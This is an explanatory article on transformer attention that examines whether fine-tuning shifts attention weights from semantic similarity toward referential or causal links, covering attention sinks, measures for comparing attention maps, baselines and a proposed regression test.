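# Whether Fine-Tuning Shifts Attention in Language Models from Semantic Proximity to Causal or Referential Dependencies

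## What attention is, and what the claimed shift would be

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Almost all of today's models use the transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central operation, attention, updates the network's internal representation of a word by mixing in information from other words in the text. The attention weights are numbers that set how much comes from each word. Anyone who can run the model can print these weights, and since the transformer appeared, people have used them to explain what language models do.

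Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it with a shorter round of training on a task, on instructions or on feedback. One claim about fine-tuning is that it redirects attention. On this view, a pretrained model gives most of its attention weight to words of similar meaning, and fine-tuning moves that weight toward words linked by reference (a pronoun and the noun it stands for) or by cause and effect. If that is right, fine-tuning changes how a model connects the parts of a text, as well as the model's tone and willingness to follow instructions.

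### Tokens, vectors, layers and heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). In the original transformer, each vector had 512 numbers. Before the first layer, the vector depends only on the token and its position, so "bank" at a given position starts with the same vector whether the text is about rivers or loans.

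The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, about 12 in a small model and 96 or more in a large one. In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, and a feedforward network then processes each vector separately. Information moves between tokens only in the attention step. After a few layers, the vector at a given position holds a lot of information about the surrounding text and sometimes little about the token at that position.

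Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, so one can connect pronouns with nouns while another connects every word with the word before it. An attention map is the table of all the weights one head computes on one text, with one row for each token that receives an update. O'Desky (2026), who analyzed fourteen models in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, counts 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2 and 1,280 in Mistral-Small-24B. Each model produces that many maps for a single sentence, so "the model's attention" could mean any of them, or some average.

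### From a query to a weighted sum

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) first presents a deliberately simplified version of attention. It compares the current token's vector with each earlier token's vector by taking their dot product. A larger dot product means the vectors are more similar, and each earlier token contributes in proportion to its similarity. If transformers worked this way, attention would by construction follow semantic proximity, or closeness in meaning, which is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The claim that attention follows semantic proximity before fine-tuning may come partly from this way of teaching the subject.

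Real heads add a step. Each head multiplies every token's vector $x$ by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and so obtains three new vectors. The query represents the token as the one that receives the update. The key represents it as a possible source for other tokens. The value is the content that it passes on. To update token $i$, the head then proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the dot product of the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ that is available.
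2. It divides each result by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This gives the score $s_{ij}$.
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights are then positive and add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

In symbols, for one token and then for all tokens at once:

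$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Step 2 divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because vectors with more entries tend to give larger scores. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradient is almost zero, which would slow training. They used $d_k = 64$ and so divided by 8. Another learned matrix maps the weighted sum back to the model's full vector size, and the layer adds the result to the vector of token $i$.

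Take the sentence "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and suppose that some head gives these scores in the row for "it", leaving the other tokens aside:

| Token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| trophy | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| suitcase | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| because | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The update to "it" is then 0.67 times the value vector of "trophy", plus 0.24 times that of "suitcase", plus 0.09 times that of "because".

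The weights depend only on differences between scores, so a token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.72 times its weight, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11. Raising one token's score also lowers the weight on every other token. If fine-tuning raised the score of "suitcase" from 1 to 2 and left the other scores unchanged, the weight on "trophy" would drop from 0.67 to 0.47. A fall in the weight on words of similar meaning can therefore be a side effect of a higher score on any other token, even an attention sink. An attention sink is a token (often the first) that, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), draws a disproportionate share of attention regardless of semantic relevance.

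### Encoders, decoders and the word "big"

Readers of the trophy sentence use the word "big" to work out that "it" means the trophy, but "big" comes after "it". Whether a model can use "big" when processing "it" depends on the type of model.

An encoder, such as Google's BERT, processes the whole text at once, and every token can attend to the tokens before and after it. A decoder, the type behind GPT, Llama and most current chatbots, predicts each token from the preceding ones. Decoders use a causal mask so that the model can't see the tokens it is supposed to predict. Before the softmax, the model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights exactly zero.

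In an encoder, the row for "it" can reflect the word "big", but in a decoder it can't, because "big" comes later. If the sentence ends instead with "because it is too small", "it" refers to the suitcase, but the text up to and including "it" is the same. A decoder therefore computes the same row for "it" in both sentences, in every head of every layer. Fine-tuning can change that row but can't make it right for both sentences. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point with a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired, or too wide: a left-to-right model's representation of "it" may well include something of both nouns. The decoder can resolve the pronoun only in later rows, at "big" or at the tokens of an answer to a question about the sentence. A study that checks only the pronoun's row in a decoder therefore measures attention computed before the text shows which noun "it"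 refers to.

The best-known pictures of attention following reference come from encoders. In the Google blog post *Transformer*, Uszkoreit (2017) showed the attention weights for "it" in two sentences, one where the pronoun refers to an animal and one where it refers to a street. The model translated English into French, where the two nouns differ in gender, so translating "it" correctly requires identifying the right noun. One of the eight heads between the fifth and sixth layers gave the larger weight to the right noun in both sentences. Vaswani and colleagues printed a similar picture for "its", in which two heads in the fifth of six layers had sharply focused weights for that word. They wrote that these heads were "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", the task of finding what a pronoun refers to. The sentences and heads in these pictures were hand-picked. The models had also learned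 translation from scratch, so there is no earlier state to compare them with. The pictures make it believable that a head can track reference, but they don't show whether fine-tuning has anything to do with it.

### Why a high weight need not mean similar meaning

Writing the query and the key out in full makes it clearer what a score is. Since $q_i = x_i W_Q$ and $k_j = x_j W_K$,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \, W_Q W_K^{T} \, x_j^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

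The two matrices act as one, $W = W_Q W_K^{T}$, and the score is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) describes $W$ as an alternative metric that the model learns for the space of token vectors. If $W$ were the identity matrix, the score would be the plain dot product and high weight would mean similar vectors, but nothing in the design makes $W$ the identity.

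A two-dimensional example shows how much attention scores can differ from cosine similarity. Let token $a$ have the vector (1, 0) and token $b$ the vector (0, 1), so that their cosine similarity is zero, and let $W$ have a 1 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere. Without scaling, the score from $a$ to $b$ is 1, while the score from $a$ to an exact copy of itself is 0, so this head gives an unrelated token a higher score than an identical one. The score from $b$ to $a$ is 0, so the scores are not symmetric.

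Attention heads have separate query and key matrices so that they can represent one-way relations. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) contrasts "the river flooded the bank", which makes sense, with "the bank flooded the river", which does not. A symmetric measure of association captures the link between "bank" and "flooded" but doesn't distinguish cause from effect. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the same reason for using two matrices: a single shared matrix would make relations between words symmetric, which they usually aren't. The architecture can therefore represent directed relations from the start of pretraining and doesn't need fine-tuning to do so.

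O'Desky examined the symmetric part of $W$ in 9,512 pretrained heads. This is the part of the score that stays the same when two vectors trade places. Each of its nonzero eigenvalues belongs to a direction in the vector space. Agreement between two vectors along that direction raises the score if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. In every head, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative. Training doesn't explain this even split, since O'Desky proves that almost any pair of query and key matrices of the usual shape produces it. But the sizes of the eigenvalues are learned. By size, 57% of the heads leaned positive, 14% leaned negative, and the rest were close to balanced. Pretrained heads thus have some tendency to give similar vectors higher scores, with many exceptions. How this applies to words is less certain, because the analysis doesn't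 identify what the directions encode.

Saponati and colleagues compared the matrix $W$ across many model families, including BERT, GPT, LLaMA3 and Mistral, and found it more symmetric in encoders than in decoders. Their explanation is that an encoder's training uses each word both as context for the others and as something to predict from them, so the two directions get nearly the same updates, whereas a decoder only uses earlier words to predict later ones. Decoders instead had a few columns of $W$ with unusually large entries. They call this "directionality", but the term doesn't refer to the direction from cause to effect. Any such shift during fine-tuning would therefore probably start from a different point in encoders than in decoders.

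One attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, works against semantic proximity. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, tested it on 185 sentences of the form "five cities are all cities in some country", each with one foreign city. In 98% of them, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In the vectors entering the head, the average cosine between a country and its own cities is +0.17. After the query and key matrices are applied, it is −0.47, compared with about zero for cities elsewhere, so the head turns closeness in meaning into a low score. Its behavior was much less tidy on ordinary text, and the researchers say they isolated only part of what it does.

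The same head shows how reading attention maps word by word can mislead. In one text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a", and when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Anyone who scored this map by the dictionary meanings of "Ivory" and "a" would have missed that information and taken the weight for noise.

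### What fine-tuning changes

Jurafsky and Martin justify further training by pointing to the limits of a model trained only to predict the next word. Kinds of fine-tuning differ in which parameters they change and where the training signal comes from.

Full fine-tuning can update every matrix in the model. LoRA freezes the original matrices and trains only what the course page *post training* calls "low-rank adapter weights". It adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a frozen matrix $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

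Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good output. It "keeps the same next-token objective as pretraining" (Ma, 2026, *Efficient AI Lecture 14*) but changes the data. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts and receives feedback on which were better, as Zhou explains in a series of articles on post-training. This feedback may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check.

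Neither objective includes a target for attention. Training rewards the right next token or the better answer, and attention weights change only as far as that helps. They can change in more than one way, because the score depends on $W_Q$, $W_K$ and the two token vectors. If fine-tuning leaves a head's own matrices alone but alters an earlier layer, the head receives different vectors and its map changes anyway. A changed map therefore doesn't prove that the head itself has learned anything. Fine-tuning can also improve the answers without changing any attention weights, by altering only the value matrices or feedforward networks of the last layer.

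### Distance, meaning and three uses of "causal"

Textual distance, the number of tokens between two tokens, is easy to confuse with semantic proximity, since "close" can mean either. In the trophy sentence, one word separates "it" from "suitcase" and seven separate it from "trophy". Distance has its own effect on the attention score. The original transformer adds position vectors to the token vectors. A newer method, RoPE, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on how far apart they are, and another, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty for each token of distance. If fine-tuning makes a head attend further back, the head may shift weight from neighboring words to distant antecedents without any change in how it handles meaning or reference. A comparison that doesn't hold distance constant can mistake this for the claimed shift.

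Two words can be close in meaning and also linked by a causal or referential dependency. "Fire" and "smoke" are close in meaning partly because fire causes smoke, and in "the dog … the animal" the two expressions can be near-synonyms that refer to the same creature. More attention between such words could reflect either relation. Only pairs that have one relation without the other can distinguish them, and pronouns are useful for this because "it" has so little meaning of its own.

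The word "causal" also has three senses here. The causal mask restricts attention by the order of the text, regardless of what causes what in the world. A causal dependency is a link between the words for a cause and the words for its effect. In the trophy sentence, the trophy's size is the cause and the failure to fit is the effect, but the effect comes first, so in a decoder "big" can attend to "fit" but "fit" can't attend to "big". Causal influence is the change in the model's output when someone alters one token, weight or head and holds everything else fixed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the basic test for a token, which is to remove it and see whether the probability of the prediction changes. Even a comma can have this kind of influence, while a word that states a cause may have none. A large attention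 weight doesn't guarantee influence either, partly because a weight of 0.67 on a very short value vector adds almost nothing.

### The claim in four parts

With these distinctions in place, the claim comes apart into four statements, each of which could be true or false by itself:

1. Before fine-tuning, attention weights follow semantic proximity.
2. Fine-tuning weakens that relation.
3. Fine-tuning strengthens the weights along referential or causal dependencies.
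4. The fine-tuned model relies on the new pattern to produce its output.

Testing whether attention in a pretrained model follows semantic proximity requires only the model, a measure of similarity, and a choice of which heads to count. That choice matters because an average over a thousand heads can stay flat while a handful change a great deal. On a rival account, pretrained models already track reference. Liu's lecture notes, *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, list coreference (which expressions refer to the same entity) among the things that pretraining teaches, along with word meanings. The notes are a teaching summary and report no measurements for this, but if it also holds for attention, fine-tuning may have little left to add.

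Testing either claim about change requires running the same text through the same model before and after fine-tuning. A fall in attention to similar words doesn't establish a rise in attention to causes or referents, or the reverse. Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, so weight lost by similar words must move to other tokens, but these may be a separator or the previous token. A pronoun's antecedent may also gain weight from punctuation while similar words keep all of theirs. Evidence about reference doesn't establish a change for cause either, since a head that has become better at linking pronouns to their antecedents need not have become better at handling "because".

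An attention map can't show whether the model relies on its attention weights to do the task. Testing that requires changing the weights or switching off the heads in question, then checking whether the fine-tuned model gets worse. Better answers about trophies and suitcases after fine-tuning wouldn't show this reliance either, since the improvement could come from the value vectors or the feedforward networks.

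## How attention maps are measured and compared

Testing the claim takes numbers that describe an attention map and numbers that describe how two maps differ. Researchers use several of each, and their choice can decide the answer. Take the sentence "Rex saw a cat, and the dog barked", and suppose that one head has these weights in the row for "dog", with nothing on the remaining tokens:

| Token | Role | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
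|---|---|---|---|
| start of text | attention sink | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Rex | antecedent | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| cat | distractor of similar meaning | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| saw | other | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Fine-tuning has moved an attention weight of 0.10 from "cat" to the attention sink and left the antecedent's weight unchanged. Depending on which standard measure is used, this can look like no change, sharper focus or a shift toward reference.

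### Measures of a single map

The simplest measure looks only at the token with the largest weight. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. Given word $i$, the head's prediction is the other word that receives the most weight:

$$\hat{\jmath}(i) = \arg\max_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}$$

The head's score for a relation is the percentage of cases in which the predicted word has that relation to word $i$. In the example, the sink gets the most attention both before and after fine-tuning. If the sink is excluded, "cat" gets the most before fine-tuning and three words tie afterwards, so an extra 0.001 on "Rex" would turn a wrong prediction into a right one. But if "Rex" had risen from 0.10 to 0.19 while "cat" stayed at 0.20, the score wouldn't have changed.

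A second approach adds up all the weight that goes to a class of tokens or pairs. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, did this for parts of speech and for grammatical relations in GPT-2. With $R_{ij}$ equal to 1 if tokens $i$ and $j$ have the relation and 0 otherwise, the share is

$$P_R = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij} R_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}}$$

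where the sums run over every sentence in the collection. Replacing $R_{ij}$ with the distance $i-j$ gives the average number of tokens that a head looks back. The share picks up small changes that the most-attended token misses, but it depends on how common the relation is, and on what the analyst does with the sink. Vig and Belinkov left out all attention to the first token, which took 57% of the total in GPT-2. By that rule, the share of "Rex" in the example rises from 0.10/0.40, or 25%, to 0.10/0.30, or 33%, although its weight is the same.

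Entropy measures how widely a row spreads its weight:

$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy is 0 if one token gets all the attention and $\ln n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally. In the example, it falls from 1.09 to 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which looks like sharper focus, but without the sink it rises from 1.04 to 1.10, which looks like broader focus. Entropy also does not depend on which token gets which weight. If fine-tuning had only swapped the weights of "cat" and "Rex", which is the kind of shift the claim describes, entropy would have stayed at 1.09.

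### Measures of the difference between two maps

Cosine similarity treats each map as one long list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}$$

*DeformAr* (2025), a study of models that find names in text, computes cosine similarity for each head on each test sentence, then averages over the sentences. A value of 1 means that the maps are proportional. The example row gives 0.98, which most readers would take to mean no change, but swapping "cat" and "Rex" would also give 0.98. Large entries dominate the score, and here the sink supplies 0.42 of the 0.46 in the numerator. Two maps with the same strong sink therefore score as similar almost regardless of the attention weights on the other words.

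The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two rows $p$ and $q$ with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$D_{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical rows to $\ln 2$, about 0.693. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) explains this range and applies the measure to a model's predictions. *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?* (2023) applies it to attention, comparing fine-tuned models with their frozen originals and averaging over tokens, heads and sentences. In the example, the divergence is 0.010, and the swap would give 0.017. It distinguishes the two cases slightly better than cosine does because it responds to relative changes, such as a weight that doubles.

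Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, if work is the amount of weight moved times the distance it travels:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q) = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{j,k} T_{jk}\, d(j,k), \qquad \sum_k T_{jk} = p_j, \quad \sum_j T_{jk} = q_k$$

Here $T_{jk}$ is the weight moved from token $j$ to token $k$. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) used this measure alongside entropy, because a row can change a lot while its entropy stays similar. The result depends on the choice of $d$. If $d$ counts positions in the text, the measure reflects how far the weight moves in the text, regardless of meaning or reference. Moving 0.10 of the weight from "cat" to the start of the text, four positions away, adds 0.40 to the total, while moving it to "Rex", three positions away, adds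 0.30.

| Measure | Before | After | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the antecedent | 0.10 | 0.10 | no change |
| Antecedent's share without the sink | 25% | 33% | shift to reference |
| Entropy | 1.09 | 0.94 | sharper focus |
| Entropy without the sink | 1.04 | 1.10 | broader focus |
| Cosine similarity of the two rows | – | 0.98 | almost no change |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of the two rows | – | 0.010 | almost no change |

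The cosine, the divergence and the earth mover's distance can show that fine-tuning changed a map, but not which kinds of words gained attention. By themselves, they can't support the claim that attention shifts toward referential or causal dependencies. Every measure here also uses only the attention weights, which, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, overlooks the size of the vectors that the weights multiply.

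### Attention sinks

Several of these disagreements come from the attention sink, a term from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They were studying a way to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens, and found that models broke down as soon as the first tokens dropped out. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. On a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, but only 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the position of the tokens mattered far more than their meaning.

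Xiao and colleagues traced sinks to the softmax. The weights in a row must add up to 1, so a head must distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. The first tokens can collect this weight because every later token can attend to them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found support for this explanation. Models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when trained with a sigmoid without normalization, which doesn't force the weights to add up to 1.

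In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that almost 80% of Llama 3.1 405B's attention on a typical prompt goes to the token that marks the start of the text. They argue that models put so much attention on one token because such a sink prevents over-mixing. Each layer blends information from different tokens, so after many layers their vectors could become too similar to be useful. To test this, they changed a single word in Gemma 7B's input (such as "greatest" to "best") and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the start token.

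They also looked at a head in Gemma that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the start token, which has the shortest value vector, so the head is in effect switched off. Clark and colleagues had suggested that heads in BERT are switched off in the same way when they attend to the separator token, which receives more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. They found that changing the weight on the separator barely affected BERT's output.

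On this account, the head in the example has mostly become less active. It attends less to "cat" and no more to "Rex", so a report that attention to the antecedent rose from 25% to 33% would be misleading. Leaving out the sink is reasonable when the question is how a head divides its remaining attention, but a study that does so should also give the original weights. Sinks may also not be as empty as this account suggests. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, cites an analysis arguing that the sink encodes global information that affects the output.

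Attention sinks can also form at tokens other than the first. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace the sink to the way attention averages value vectors. The first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector is not averaged with others, and its variance differs from that of later tokens. Certain neurons in the feedforward networks then amplify the difference. The researchers created sinks at arbitrary positions by altering the attention mask or raising the variance of chosen tokens. It is therefore safer to find a model's sinks by checking which tokens collect weight across many unrelated texts than to delete the first column of each map.

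Fine-tuning for chat seems to leave most sinks in place. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 0.3 of the attention weight on average. By this measure, 92.5% of heads in the base LLaMA2-7B had a sink, compared with 92.9% in the chat version. The figures for LLaMA3-8B were 99.0% and 98.9%. Mistral-7B changed more, from 97.5% to 88.3%. But the count would not change if a head's sink grew from 0.60 to 0.70, because both values are above the threshold.

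### Averages over heads, and words in pieces

A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so most studies average across them. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measures the change in each head's map and then averages over the heads in a layer. If the weight on antecedents rises by 0.40 in one of a layer's 32 heads and stays the same in the rest, the layer's average rises by only 0.0125. If one head gains 0.2 on antecedents and another loses 0.2, the changes cancel out when the maps are averaged before the change is measured. Measuring each head first and then averaging the sizes of the changes preserves both.

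Averaging can also hide a change in a single token's row. *Pretrained Transformers for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2020) compares BERT before and after fine-tuning and finds that the average of all attention distributions keeps roughly the same pattern, while the row for [CLS], the special token that BERT's classifiers read, differs significantly. This row has little effect on the average because it is one of many, but it may be the most important row for a classifier.

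Averaging attention across heads loses more information when the heads differ more. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer of BERT often behave alike. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) describes three heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B that differ so much that their average would not describe any of them. In one, tokens mainly attend to themselves. In another, many later tokens attend to a newly derived statement. The third links a statement to a copy of it elsewhere in the text.

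BERT-base has 144 attention heads, so if each is examined separately, the best one will score well on many relations by luck. A fair test uses one set of sentences to choose the head and another to measure it.

Linguists label whole words, but models often split words into several tokens, so the tokens have to be matched to words before attention is measured. Clark and colleagues add up the weights *to* the pieces of a split word and average the weights *from* its pieces, so the attention from each word still totals 1. Adding up the pieces can change which word gets the most attention. If a model splits "suitcase" into two pieces with weights of 0.15 each, another noun with a weight of 0.20 ranks above either piece but below the whole word, which has 0.30. In a decoder, averaging is questionable because the model computes the weights from the first piece without using the rest of the word.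 The weights from the last piece are probably a better choice.

### Baselines for a relation score

A head that picks the right word 70% of the time is impressive only if a simple rule would do much worse. Clark and colleagues compare each head with the best fixed offset for the relation, which is a rule such as "always pick the next word". For the link between a verb and its direct object, the best head scored 86.8% and the best offset 40.0%. For nouns that modify other nouns, the scores were 70.4% and 70.2%, so that head may have learned only a fixed offset.

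Vig and Belinkov found an even clearer case in GPT-2, where the head whose attention best matched grammatical relations attended to the previous token whatever the text. It gave 42% of its attention to grammatically related words, which is the same as the chance that neighboring words in their texts are related. They detected this with a measure of how much a head's attention weights vary from sentence to sentence, on which the head scored 0.004 out of 1.

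Reference needs a different baseline because antecedents can be far away. In Clark and colleagues' test, choosing the nearest other mention of any entity was correct 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest mention with the same main word was correct 52% of the time. An attention head that only matched repeated words could therefore find about half the antecedents through semantic proximity alone. A higher reference score after fine-tuning is evidence of a shift toward referential dependencies only if the score also rises when the antecedent has a different main word.

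Researchers also use models with random weights as a baseline, particularly when they train a classifier on attention maps. Clark and colleagues trained one to find each word's grammatical parent from BERT's attention maps and word vectors. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 30% when most of BERT's weights were random. A network given only the word vectors and the distances between words reached 58%, so a good part of the 77% didn't require attention.

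Control tasks check whether a head responds to the relation itself or just to words that often occur together. *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces two for BERT and its later variant RoBERTa. One replaces a word with another form of itself, so that "members introduced legislation" becomes "members introduction legislation", which keeps most of the meaning but breaks the grammar. The other labels a random, unrelated pair of words as if it had the relation. A head that does well on these controls probably isn't tracking grammar, so the researchers ranked such heads lower.

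The researchers ranked the heads for five relations, including coreference, with two kinds of method. In one, they used the most-attended words. In the other, they masked a word and checked which other word's attention changed most. If both kinds of method find the heads that encode a relation, their rankings should agree. Without controls, they hardly agreed. The rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was at most 0.38 in BERT and 0.49 in RoBERTa. The controls raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.79 in BERT and by 0.14 to 0.53 in RoBERTa, with the largest gains when the researchers used both controls. Rankings also became more stable across short and long sentences.

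The detailed scores, however, suggest that association between words still accounts for much of the success of even the heads that survived the controls. Without controls, BERT's five top-ranked heads by the most-attended method had the right word among their top three in 54% of normal sentences and 68% of ungrammatical ones. With both controls, the figures were 55% and 53%, so the heads found the right word almost as often when the grammar was broken. The study covered only pretrained models, and its coreference labels came from another model that made some errors. A before-and-after comparison should apply the same controls to both versions of the model and count only the improvement that doesn't also appear in the controls.

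### A regression that would test the claim

Similar meaning, short distance and shared reference often occur together, and none of the measures so far separates them. A regression can, by estimating how much each property adds to the attention score when the others stay the same. For the claim here, one could fit this equation to the scores of one head in a decoder, for each token $i$ and each earlier token $j$:

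$$s_{ij} = a_i + \beta_{1}\,\mathrm{sim}_{ij} + \beta_{2}\ln(i-j) + \beta_{3}\,\mathrm{ref}_{ij} + \beta_{4}\,\mathrm{cause}_{ij} + \beta_{5}\,\mathrm{sink}_{j} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two words, and $i-j$ is their distance in the text. The next two variables are 1 if human annotators marked the pair as linked by reference or by cause, and 0 otherwise. The variable $\mathrm{sink}_j$ is 1 if token $j$ is a sink, $a_i$ is a constant for each row, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the unexplained remainder.

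The equation uses scores because, unlike weights, they don't fall when the sink grows stronger. An analyst who has only the weights can use their logarithms, since

$$\ln \alpha_{ij} = s_{ij} - \ln \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$$

and the last term is the same for the whole row, which means that $a_i$ absorbs it. The coefficients come out the same. They are also easy to interpret: if $\beta_3$ is 0.5, a referential link multiplies a token's weight by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, relative to an otherwise identical token.

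One would fit the equation to the model's attention on the same texts before and after fine-tuning. If the claim is right, $\beta_1$ starts out positive and then falls, and $\beta_3$ or $\beta_4$ rises. In the example with Rex, the weight of "cat" was twice that of the unrelated word "saw" before fine-tuning and equal to it afterwards, a fall of 0.69 in the relative score. "Rex" had the same weight as "saw" both times. If other sentences showed the same pattern, $\beta_1$ would fall and $\beta_3$ would not change, which would mean that attention to similar words had weakened without any shift to reference.

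Some design choices could still produce a false result. If $\mathrm{sim}_{ij}$ comes from the model's own vectors, fine-tuning changes the similarity measure as well as the attention scores. Fixed word vectors from another source avoid this, but they leave out the information the model adds to each vector from the surrounding text. The texts also need enough pairs like "Rex" and "dog", which share a referent but not a meaning, and like "cat" and "dog", which are similar in meaning but have different referents. Otherwise the regression can't separate $\beta_1$ from $\beta_3$. And if fine-tuning makes all of a head's scores 20% larger, every coefficient grows by 20%, including $\beta_3$, so a rise in $\beta_3$ is much better evidence of a shift if $\beta_1$ falls at the same time.

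Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so about 51 would show a "significant" change by chance at the usual 5% level, even if fine-tuning had no systematic effect. Pairs from the same sentence aren't independent, so the margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole sentences.

The most useful addition would be a second copy of the model, fine-tuned for just as long on a control task that doesn't depend on reference or cause, such as counting words. If $\beta_3$ rises equally in both copies, the rise comes from further training in general, not from learning to follow reference.

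## Observational evidence on what attention tracks before fine-tuning

If attention in a pretrained model mainly followed semantic proximity, the coefficient $\beta_1$ in that regression would be clearly positive in most heads before any fine-tuning. Researchers have mostly started instead from a named relation, such as the link between a verb and its object, and searched a pretrained model for a head whose attention matches it. These searches can show that some heads track something other than meaning, but they provide little evidence about the many heads that match no named relation.

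A word is closest in meaning to itself, so attention that followed semantic proximity would put a lot of weight on the current token. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and found that most heads put little weight on the current token. This rules out only the most literal version of the claim that attention follows semantic proximity. A layer adds each head's output to the vector the token already has, so retrieving the token's own content again adds little.

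### Position, identity and structure

Researchers have given names to several types of head that turn up in many models. Take the text "Rex chased the old cat, then Rex":

| Type of head | Example of its attention | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | "cat" to itself | position |
| Previous-token | "cat" to "old" | position |
| Duplicate-token | second "Rex" to first "Rex" | identity |
| Induction | second "Rex" to "chased" | identity, then position |
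| Syntactic | "cat" to "chased" | grammatical structure |

Diagonal and previous-token heads are positional, because they attend at a fixed distance whatever the words are. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five that put more than half on the next one.

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) worked out how a decoder can build heads that attend to a fixed relative position. They studied Gemma 7B, which uses rotary positional encodings (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by a fixed angle per token. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. If a head gives every token the same key, and a query equal to that key turned back by one step, the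 rotations line up exactly for the previous token, so that token gets the highest score. Gemma has a previous-token head in its first layer and a diagonal head in its last layer that work in much the same way, using the fast pairs.

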